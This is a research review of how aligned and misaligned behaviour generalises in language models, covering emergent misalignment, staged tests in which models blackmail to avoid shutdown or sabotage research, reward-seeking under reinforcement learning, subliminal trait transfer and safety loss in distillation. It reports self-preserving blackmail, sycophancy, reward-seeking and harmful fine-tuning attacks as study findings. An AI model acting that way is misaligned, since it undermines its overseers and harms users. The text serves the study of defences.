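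Alignment training differs from image classification in that the correct response to a new case is not always settled in advance. A drawing of a dog is still labelled "dog", so an image classifier can be tested on drawings against known labels. When Chormai and colleagues' student models learned the pasted digits instead of the wading birds, the test labels exposed the mistake at once. Demonstrations of good behaviour also fit many rules, but no fixed set of labels shows which rule the developer meant. Suppose every training example about locks is a refusal to explain how to open one. A model could learn to refuse burglars, or to refuse anyone who mentions a lock. Both rules fit the data, but they lead to different responses when a tenant asks how to get past a jammed lock on their own door. Someone has to decide which response is right before anyone can score the model's answer.

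Wider generalisation isn't always an improvement. It is welcome when an image classifier's accuracy carries over to new cameras, but a developer who wants a model's honesty to extend to every subject won't want a bad habit learned from a flawed dataset to spread too.

### Bad advice that spreads

The best-known case of trained behaviour spreading beyond its data is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and co-workers described it in 2025 after training models on code with security flaws. Turner and co-workers then produced it by training models on dangerous advice about medicine and extreme sports. Researchers usually found out how far the behaviour had spread only after training.

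In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in how far a trained trait spreads. They fine-tuned four transformers and one Mamba model, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on answers about a single subject. Some datasets contained unsafe advice, such as telling a new skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. Others contained sycophantic answers that agreed with the user's false beliefs about law or medicine. A separate language model judged how often the fine-tuned models showed the trait on new questions about the training subject (ID) and on questions about other subjects, such as cooking or do-it-yourself repairs (OOD).

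For each pair of subjects, the team fitted a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{OOD}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{ID}}),$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that show the trait. This is the probit-linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found for classifiers, with the frequency of a behaviour in place of accuracy. In the main comparison, which covered 14 pairs of subjects, a single line explained at least 90% of the variance across all five models and every training setting.

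That figure makes the relationship look tighter than it is. The team varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, so the models learned almost nothing in some runs and learned the trait thoroughly in others, and a spread that wide makes a good fit easier to get. In a harder test, which fits the line on four models and predicts the fifth's OOD rates from its ID rates, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Such a prediction can fail when one model's slope differs from the rest. For training on sports advice and testing on medical questions, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

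Developers also have to calibrate the line for each pair of subjects. A developer who has measured how unsafe medical advice carries over to repair advice can estimate the effect for the next model, but can't use the method to estimate it for a subject that nobody has tested.

### Changing the slope

Most common ways of restraining fine-tuning moved models along the line without changing it. Weight decay keeps a model's weights small, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full weight matrices. In Qwen2.5-14B, the model that Mukherjee and colleagues studied most closely, neither changed the slope for unsafe advice by more than 0.13. Stronger restraint can still reduce how far a behaviour spreads, mainly because the model learns less of it.

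Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. The team updated only three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For training on medical advice and testing on repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when the last three were. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

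Suppose, for illustration, that both lines have an intercept of −1. At an ID rate of 50%, the probit is 0, so the OOD rate is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%, whichever layers the developer trained. At an ID rate of 84%, the probit is about 1, so the OOD rate is $\Phi(-0.37)$, or about 36%, for the early layers and $\Phi(-0.63)$, or about 26%, for the late ones.

| Unsafe answers, training subject | Other subject, slope 0.63 | Other subject, slope 0.37 |
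|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 36% | 26% |
| 98% | 62% | 41% |

In the first row, the shallower slope gives *more* unsafe answers on the other subject. Real lines have different intercepts and cross at different points, but the crossing explains why Mukherjee and colleagues claim a benefit from late-layer training only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

Training only the early layers can spread a behaviour further than training the whole model. When OLMo-3-7B was trained on medical advice and tested on sports, the slope was 1.15 for training the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three.

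Sycophancy was an exception, occurring at roughly the same rate on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the team updated. The reason for the depth effect is unclear. The team tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal signals while it generates text, and got the most unsafe answers by steering the middle layers. But the slope showed no consistent trend with the depth of the steered layer, so the layers where steering works best don't explain why training early layers spreads the behaviour.

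In all of these experiments, the models learned traits that developers want to avoid. If depth had the same effect on good behaviour, a developer would want to train the early layers so that the behaviour generalised further, but the effects of a few bad examples in the dataset would then spread further too. The results for sycophancy are a reason not to assume that depth has the same effect on good behaviour.

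### When good behaviour does not spread

Alignment training can also generalise too little, as Anthropic found with its Claude models. In tests from 2025, models from several companies acted as autonomous agents in fictional dilemmas, and some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training had not covered such settings well enough, because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chat without the tools that an agent uses. In the new setting, the model seems to have fallen back on patterns from pretraining data, which includes a great deal of fiction about dangerous AI. In one sabotage test, the model behaved significantly worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude".

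The team tried to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4 with extra training data. They measured the model's average misalignment rate across three staged tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests in which the AI behaves well, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
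| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the rate fell by only seven points, even though every one of about 10,000 examples showed an AI turning down a temptation very similar to those in the test. For the third row, a model wrote the responses with an added instruction, such as one to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, which the team removed before training. The AI's actions were acceptable in both datasets, but the new responses more often explained why the tempting action would be wrong.

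The advice data are quite different from the tests. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI helps the user think it through. The AI uses no tools and faces no temptation itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests.

Dissimilar training data alone are not enough. The team had Claude rewrite the first draft of each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written description of Claude's intended character. Without that step, training on the advice left the misalignment rate at 19%, hardly better than with no added data, so most of the benefit must have come from the responses' content.

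The near-copies also did less for behaviour outside the three tests. On an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either amount of near-copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on near-copies, reached a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Near-copies of a test therefore raise the score without a matching gain elsewhere, as near-duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch images in web data do, and the developer can no longer rely on the test to detect misaligned behaviour.

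Research on a different kind of training also suggests that the quality of the responses matters. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on human judgements of which answer to a question about cybercrime was safer, then tested them on questions about violence and physical harm. They also trained a second version on questions about violence, using a larger model's answers as the preferred ones. The figures show the share of OLMo-3-7B's answers that an automated filter did not flag as unsafe, for three ways of learning from such data.

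| Training objective | Trained on cybercrime, tested on violence | Trained on violence with a larger model's answers, tested on violence |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 61.6% | 95.8% |
| ORPO | 41.9% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 46.6% | 96.0% |

Changing the data mattered much more than changing the objective. Good answers about one kind of harm evidently carried over to another. With KTO, the model trained only on violence scored 99.8% on cybercrime, which was missing from its training data, compared with 65.7% for the model trained on cybercrime itself. The larger model's answers were probably also much better than the originals. A model can score well on this measure by refusing everything, so the scores don't show whether it stayed helpful. In a summarisation task, Karouzos and colleagues found that training on a larger model's answers made a model's outputs much less varied.

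### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expects of an AI before teaching it how to behave. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining data. Some discussed Claude's constitution and others were stories about AIs that behave well, but none was tailored to the blackmail test. After this training and a small amount of ordinary chat data, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents.

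The format of the training text affected some of what models learned. When the team turned the same documents into questions and answers, models trained on them recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more of it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. What the model learned also seems to have been tied partly to the name "Claude". It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

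A developer needs such gains to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, on several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions that had trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. The experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it does not show what happens when the rewards favour conflicting behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards.

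More varied reinforcement learning also helped. Adding tool descriptions and more elaborate instructions to ordinary chat tasks made scores on the staged temptations improve somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. Broad data augmentation has a similar effect on image classifiers, which learn to ignore the irrelevant variation they see in training.

Anthropic designed both the training and the tests, and most of the experiments used Sonnet and Haiku models, which are smaller than Opus. The team applied the methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but it has no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. It also doesn't know exactly what makes a story useful. Many of the stories were about AIs with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the team thinks any stories about kind and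 ethical AIs might have worked as well.

### The same demonstrations, different values

Demonstrations fit many rules, so a developer might use other data to determine which rule a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec, like Anthropic's constitution, is a document that describes how a model should behave. Between pretraining and alignment training, they trained the model on many generated documents that discuss the spec.

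In one simple experiment, two specs recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were each trained on documents about one of the specs, and then both were trained on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on only the documents showed these values less strongly, so the conversations strengthened the values even though they were identical for both copies.

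The team then applied the method to a test like Anthropic's, in which the model works as a company's email agent, learns that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The alignment training consisted only of short conversations. "Written reasoning" means that the demonstrations included the steps leading to each answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
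|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to this. Training on the documents first also meant that Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given misalignment rate, and Qwen3-32B needed 10 or 60 times fewer, depending on whether the demonstrations included reasoning. These ratios don't count the 41 million tokens of documents. But with up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, though by then the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

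How far the models had to generalise depends on which training data we compare with the test. The test is very unlike the short conversations but closer to the documents. It is about a model that faces replacement, and the spec for this experiment covers self-preservation in some detail, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and Buddhist ideas about impermanence. An analyst of image data would call this mild domain contamination, because the training data covered the test's subject in another format. The cheese experiment has less of this overlap, because its test questions came from domains that the cheese conversations did not cover, although the documents had still named the value being tested.

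Li and colleagues also compared kinds of spec. They started from five rules and wrote two versions of the same length, one explaining the values behind each rule and the other splitting the rules into detailed subrules. Both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. Explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

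The cheese experiment partly answers whether good behaviour can be separated from the data that produced it. Models trained on the same demonstrations behaved differently on new subjects because their other training data differed. A developer who reuses only the demonstrations therefore cannot count on alignment generalising in the same way.

### Good data that cause bad behaviour elsewhere

Filtering out harmful training examples is not always enough to prevent emergent misalignment, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were right for their subject, then asked the models about a different subject where the same behaviour would be wrong. For example, a farmer may reasonably choose breeding animals by sex, but an employer shouldn't choose staff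 that way.

| Training subject | Test subject | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

(The ranges are over the four models.)

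Each dataset had only about 1,000 examples, and the team had removed the few that a judge marked as misaligned. The damage was narrow, unlike emergent misalignment. Each fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers at most 2% of the time on the standard questions for detecting it, so a developer who ran only a general test would probably have missed the problem.

Adding up to 4,000 safe answers from a general safety dataset, four times the size of the training set, left misalignment on privacy high. Adding good answers about privacy substantially reduced it, and so did placing a few such answers in the prompt.

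Bakman and colleagues traced the effect to the models' internal representations. Before fine-tuning, a model represented the test questions much like the training questions. Fine-tuning then shifted both sets of representations in a similar direction, which activated the learned behaviour on the test questions too. Similarly, Mintun and colleagues found that augmenting an image classifier's training data usually helped with a corruption if the network represented the augmentation and the corruption alike. The same mechanism may therefore make both useful and harmful behaviour extend to new inputs, depending on whether the resemblance matters for what the model should do.

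The team designed the data to bring out the effect. They generated each test question to match a training example, often with similar wording. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the misalignment rate, but it stayed well above its original level. The team also found the effect in Dolly, an instruction dataset released by others, so it can arise in data that wasn't designed to produce it.

The choice of OOD test matters given these results, because one test can't stand in for the rest. The July 2026 version of the study by Boglioni and colleagues, which covers three families of language models, again found no overall pattern in how results on different OOD tests correlate after correcting for ID performance. This is consistent with the straight lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because those lines describe how much of the OOD rate follows from the ID rate, while Boglioni and colleagues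 looked at what remains. Their tests measured accuracy on a language task, so the result is only indirect evidence about alignment. But if the same holds for alignment, a model that does better on a blackmail test than its ID rate predicts could still do worse than predicted on privacy.

### Traits that rise with the reward

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because nobody writes down the behaviour the model will learn. In a common version, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Any trait that tends to occur in those answers becomes more common too.

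The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how fast this happens. Let $z$ be 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for others, and let $w$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's weight. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these answers happen to earn slightly higher rewards. An update multiplies their weight by 1.2 and leaves the weight of other answers unchanged, so the average factor is 1.04. The covariance between flattery and this factor is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. Dividing it by the average factor gives a rise of about 3 points in the share of flattering answers, to 23%, even though flattery is not a criterion in the reward.

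*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the equation closely tracked a trait in a small simulated model trained with GRPO. The trait rose when it correlated positively with the rewarded quality, fell when it correlated negatively, and could not change if no answer showed it at the start.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, when training a language model, how often a behaviour appeared after supervised fine-tuning helped predict later alignment, but reinforcement learning could change that frequency dramatically. Predictions improved when they also accounted for how much the reward favoured the behaviour. This limits how reassuring Anthropic's experiment is, because the benefit of the documents survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. Rewards that favour something else could erode that benefit.

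Varied training, which helped in Anthropic's experiments, could also make reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will score highly and does that, whatever the developer intended. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

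An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, it becomes dominant when training is varied enough.

Training across varied environments can favour general strategies over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose each success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1, and training consists of 100 successes. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there and a strategy that works everywhere each grow by a factor of about 13,800, so whichever was more common at the start remains so. If the successes are spread evenly over ten environments, each local trick succeeds ten times and grows by a factor of about 2.6, while a general strategy can still benefit from all 100 successes and grow by a factor of about 13,800. The general strategy could therefore start a thousand times rarer than the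 local tricks and finish about five times more common.

Training on varied environments favours any general strategy, including sincerely doing what the developer wants. Where the grading is accurate, sincere behaviour and reward-seeking earn the same reward, so training favours neither over the other. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grader makes mistakes. Variety should therefore be safer when the rewards are accurate in every environment, which becomes harder to ensure as developers add environments.

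Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported using synthetic documents to teach versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning about the grader's wishes. They found that later versions sided with the grader more often when its wishes conflicted with someone else's. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so neither result tests the prediction about variety. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of computing power for each copy.

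## Transferring aligned and misaligned behaviour between models

When developers distil one language model into another, the student could pick up a behavioural trait along with the teacher's abilities, even if it never sees the data that gave the teacher that trait. Developers would want this to happen with refusals of dangerous requests, but not with a bad habit that nobody noticed in the teacher.

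Experiments on unintended transfer are the stricter test of whether a trait can pass to another model without the data that produced it, because the student trains on text unrelated to the trait.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

Cloud and co-workers described subliminal learning in 2025. A student picks up a teacher's trait from text that the teacher wrote but that does not mention the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

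1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats. This goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the cat prompt.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

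The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, and the share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. They also transmitted preferences through code and paraphrased text, and they cite Bozoukov and co-workers (2025), who used paraphrases to transmit misalignment. However, most of the detailed evidence is about preferences for animals, which are much simpler than a tendency to deceive.

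Cloud and co-workers offered a theorem about shared initialisation, meaning that teacher and student start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. A simplified version shows why the topic of the outputs hardly matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its weights. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and

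$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The step never points away from the teacher, whether the input is about cats or numbers. The argument does not apply to a student with different initial weights, because it has a different $J$ and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to cats.

This matched the original experiments, in which traits passed through numbers almost exclusively between models with the same base model. But the theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, so it does not rule out transfer between models with different initial weights.

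### A steering vector in the data

The theorem also leaves open what the student actually learns from the numbers. Blank and colleagues argue that it is mostly a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations. They compute the teacher's vector as

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{cat}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation at a given layer, $x$ a number prompt and $s$ the system prompt. The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the same activations under the neutral prompt. As training went on, the student's change came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. For a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed around 0.1.

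Interventions gave stronger evidence. Blank and colleagues kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, and the student gained almost no preference for cats. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the numbers passed on the preference. In a trained student, undoing the change along its own vector removed more than half of the effect, so the vector explains most of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

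Adding the cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The filter removes any mention of cats but keeps the altered numbers. Apparently the student learns to reproduce those numbers by acquiring the vector, which also makes it fond of cats. In a different model, the direction for cats would affect the numbers differently, so training on the same numbers would not produce the fondness for cats.

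This account also predicts which traits transfer. Of the 16 animals tested, four had vectors that could not change the model's stated preference at all, and preferences for those same four also failed to transfer to a student model.

The transferred trait can depend heavily on the training format. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt to fine-tune a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 12.9% with an empty prompt and a baseline of 8.9%. They call the transfer an artefact of LoRA, because it vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same, and also concluded that transfer in language models needs an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. However, neither condition is strictly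 necessary, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer in a small model while training all its weights with plain gradient descent.

The student does not always copy the teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's log-probability of answering "green" more than its log-probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 combinations of trait and training set-up, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who checks a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss the change. The teacher and student shared a base model in all these experiments.

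### Does it work between different models?

Blank and colleagues found no transfer between model families. They trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers with a preference for cats, dogs or tigers, and each student named its teacher's preferred animal less often than before training. With Qwen teachers and OLMo students, the rate rose by 0.2 points for cats and 1.3 for dogs, and fell by 5.1 for tigers. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate at which students of four other sizes named cats changed by only −3.7 to +0.7 points when a 7-billion-parameter teacher preferred cats.

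Four months later, Tang and colleagues reported transfer across every difference they tried. They used small base models, which have had no chat training, and varied one shared property at a time. The public Pythia models that supposedly differed in initial weights turned out to share them, so the team trained new ones.

For each pair of base models, the team trained students under many settings, some on numbers from an animal-loving teacher and others, the controls, on numbers from an unmodified copy of the teacher's base model. They then counted exceedances, which are runs whose student gives the animal a higher probability than *every* control for that pair. Suppose three controls end at 0.4%, 0.9% and 1.2%, and three students of the animal-loving teacher end at 1.1%, 1.5% and 6%. Two of those students are above the highest control, so there are two exceedances. To see how many would arise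 by chance, the team repeatedly reassigned at random which run under each setting counted as the control, then counted again.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
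| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

In the last row, chance would rarely put more than about 4% of runs above the threshold, so the 14% reflects real transfer. The transfer is also weak, since the median gain leaves out the 86% of runs that did not clear the threshold. Shared initial weights helped clearly in Pythia but not in OLMo.

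The two studies can both be right. Exceedances show whether transfer happens under *some* settings, and Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students to look for it. Blank and colleagues tried three animals with much larger chat models and checked whether the students named the animal more often than before. If only one run in seven beats the controls, usually by a few points, an experiment that small could easily find nothing. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

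Later work also found weaker transfer between models with different bases. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama student then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while Qwen students reached 57% to 80%. Each setting had only one run, though smaller repeats showed the same gap. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed the skill to a student with the same base model, raising its accuracy to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron student stayed at 9.5%, level with its control, although direct training on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

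*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarises several studies in which behaviours seem to transfer between model families more easily through natural-language text than through numbers. Transfer through text is less surprising, since text can carry meaning that any model would pick up.

### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation can show the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than text alone. Tang and colleagues tested it with teachers they had given a preference for bears, and screened out any student text that mentioned animals. The preference still transferred to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families.

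Transfer probably occurs because the teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even in sentences about something else, and the student copies this. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing 43 animal words from the comparison almost eliminated transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model. Filtering the text is therefore not enough if the loss still compares probabilities for the words the filter was meant to remove.

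How a teacher acquired a trait also affects how much of it a student inherits. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach models to love bears, varying where the remark about bears appeared in each document. Teachers trained on remarks near the start liked bears about as much as those trained on remarks near the end, but the students of the first group inherited far less of the preference. The students never saw these documents, yet what they learned depended on them in a way that testing the teacher's preference would not reveal. The result comes from one animal and one small model, so this effect of position may not hold elsewhere.

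### Passing on safety deliberately

In deliberative alignment, a developer uses a strong reasoning model to teach safe behaviour to a student model. The teacher receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer filters these responses, removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the student on the resulting examples, so that the student learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

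Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested whether safety transfers from teacher to student models, using seven teachers of up to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. The students did not become as safe as their teachers, and the gap persisted after reinforcement learning. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. Teacher size mattered more for general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

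The students were often inconsistent rather than uniformly unsafe. For many of the prompts on which a student failed, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe ones to the student's original model. They ran each answer through the student as it was before and after distillation and compared the internal activations $h$ at the last token:

$$\frac{h_{\text{after}}\cdot h_{\text{before}}}{\|h_{\text{after}}\|\,\|h_{\text{before}}\|}.$$

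Unsafe answers tended to be more similar to the old model's, which may mean the student had slipped back into its old behaviour. But this is a correlation, and another possible explanation is that distillation mainly added careful reasoning and refusals, so any answer without them will look more like the old model. The measure is useful either way. Choosing the least similar of eight answers cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three safety tests. It also noticeably lowered scores on the two tests of general ability, by 8% and 11%.

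### Losing safety on harmless data

Distillation can also make a student model less safe than it was before. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. Both the teachers and the students had already been through safety training, but after distillation the students complied with more harmful requests on most tests.

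The size of the increase depended on the prompt template, the fixed format that wraps each message. A chat template adds special markers to show where the user's and model's turns begin. The team compared it with plain text, and also gave the teacher and student different formats. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the test used ordinary chat formatting.

| Chat template during distillation | Llama student, HarmBench | Gemma student, SORRY-Bench |
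|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Teacher only | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Student only | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Neither | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Both | 39.8% | 51.4% |

The combination of teacher and student formats seems to matter more than the student's format alone. By far the largest losses came when both models used the chat template, and the Llama student lost much more when both used plain text than when only one used the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, because using the chat template for only the student did slightly more harm than using it for only the teacher, but those differences are only one or two points. A mismatch might protect the student because the student learns less from the teacher when their formats differ.

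Much of the loss can also happen without a teacher. Fine-tuning the Gemma student on the same instructions in chat format, with no teacher, left it at 53.2% on SORRY-Bench, slightly worse than distillation. On HarmBench, a Qwen student reached 31.9% without a teacher and 30.8% with one. The other two students did worse with a teacher, with Llama reaching 39.8% against 22.5% without one, and Gemma 19.6% against 13.3%.

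Chat-format distillation changed the direction inside the models that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In Gemma, its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.53, compared with 0.99 after plain-text distillation. Budathoki and colleagues therefore suggest distilling in plain text and deploying with the chat template, although this makes the model somewhat less useful. The protection does not extend to harmful requests written in plain text. The Qwen student distilled in plain text complied with 57.7% of these requests on SORRY-Bench, up from 44.9% before distillation and slightly more than its chat-trained counterpart.

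### Restoring lost safety

If the original, safer model still exists, it can act as the teacher. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, studied models fine-tuned on a useful task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. After that attack, a Llama-2 model wrote good database queries but also answered about 62% of harmful prompts.

Their method trains a student that starts as a copy of the compromised model and learns from two frozen teachers. The student learns to match the original model, which mostly refuses, on harmful prompts, and the compromised model, which has the skill, on task examples. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm trains on a fixed set of examples rather than ones the student writes.

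With 1,250 task examples and 250 harmful ones, the success rate of harmful prompts fell from 62.1% to 2.4%, and the score on database queries rose slightly. The original model alone was enough to restore safety, but without the task teacher the student lost some of its skill.

This worked only if the training examples had a suitable format. The attacker had used the model's chat template. When the defenders instead trained the model on plain-text examples, harmful prompts in the chat template still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and using more than four times as much data lowered this rate only to 26.0%.

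Guo and colleagues also warn that an attacker can undo a repair by changing the prompt format, since the repaired model answered 2.4% of harmful prompts in the chat template but 19.7% in plain text. Most of that weakness was already present in the teacher, the original model before any attack, which answered 1.7% in the chat template and 18.6% in plain text. The repair had therefore returned the student to almost the same level of safety as its teacher in both formats.

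To use this method, a developer still needs the original model, examples of the task and a collection of harmful prompts. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmful training prompts, so the experiment does not show whether the repair works on kinds of harm missing from the training prompts.

### Comparison with adversarial distillation

For both image classifiers and language models, the student limits what can transfer. A more robust image classifier can produce a weaker student, and a safer language model does not reliably produce a safer student. Lee and Chung could predict the failures in image classifiers from the teacher's uncertainty on hard training images. For language models, Pathmanathan and Huang ruled out teacher size as a predictor but did not find one comparable to Lee and Chung's. Subliminal learning depends mostly on whether the student and teacher share a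 base model.

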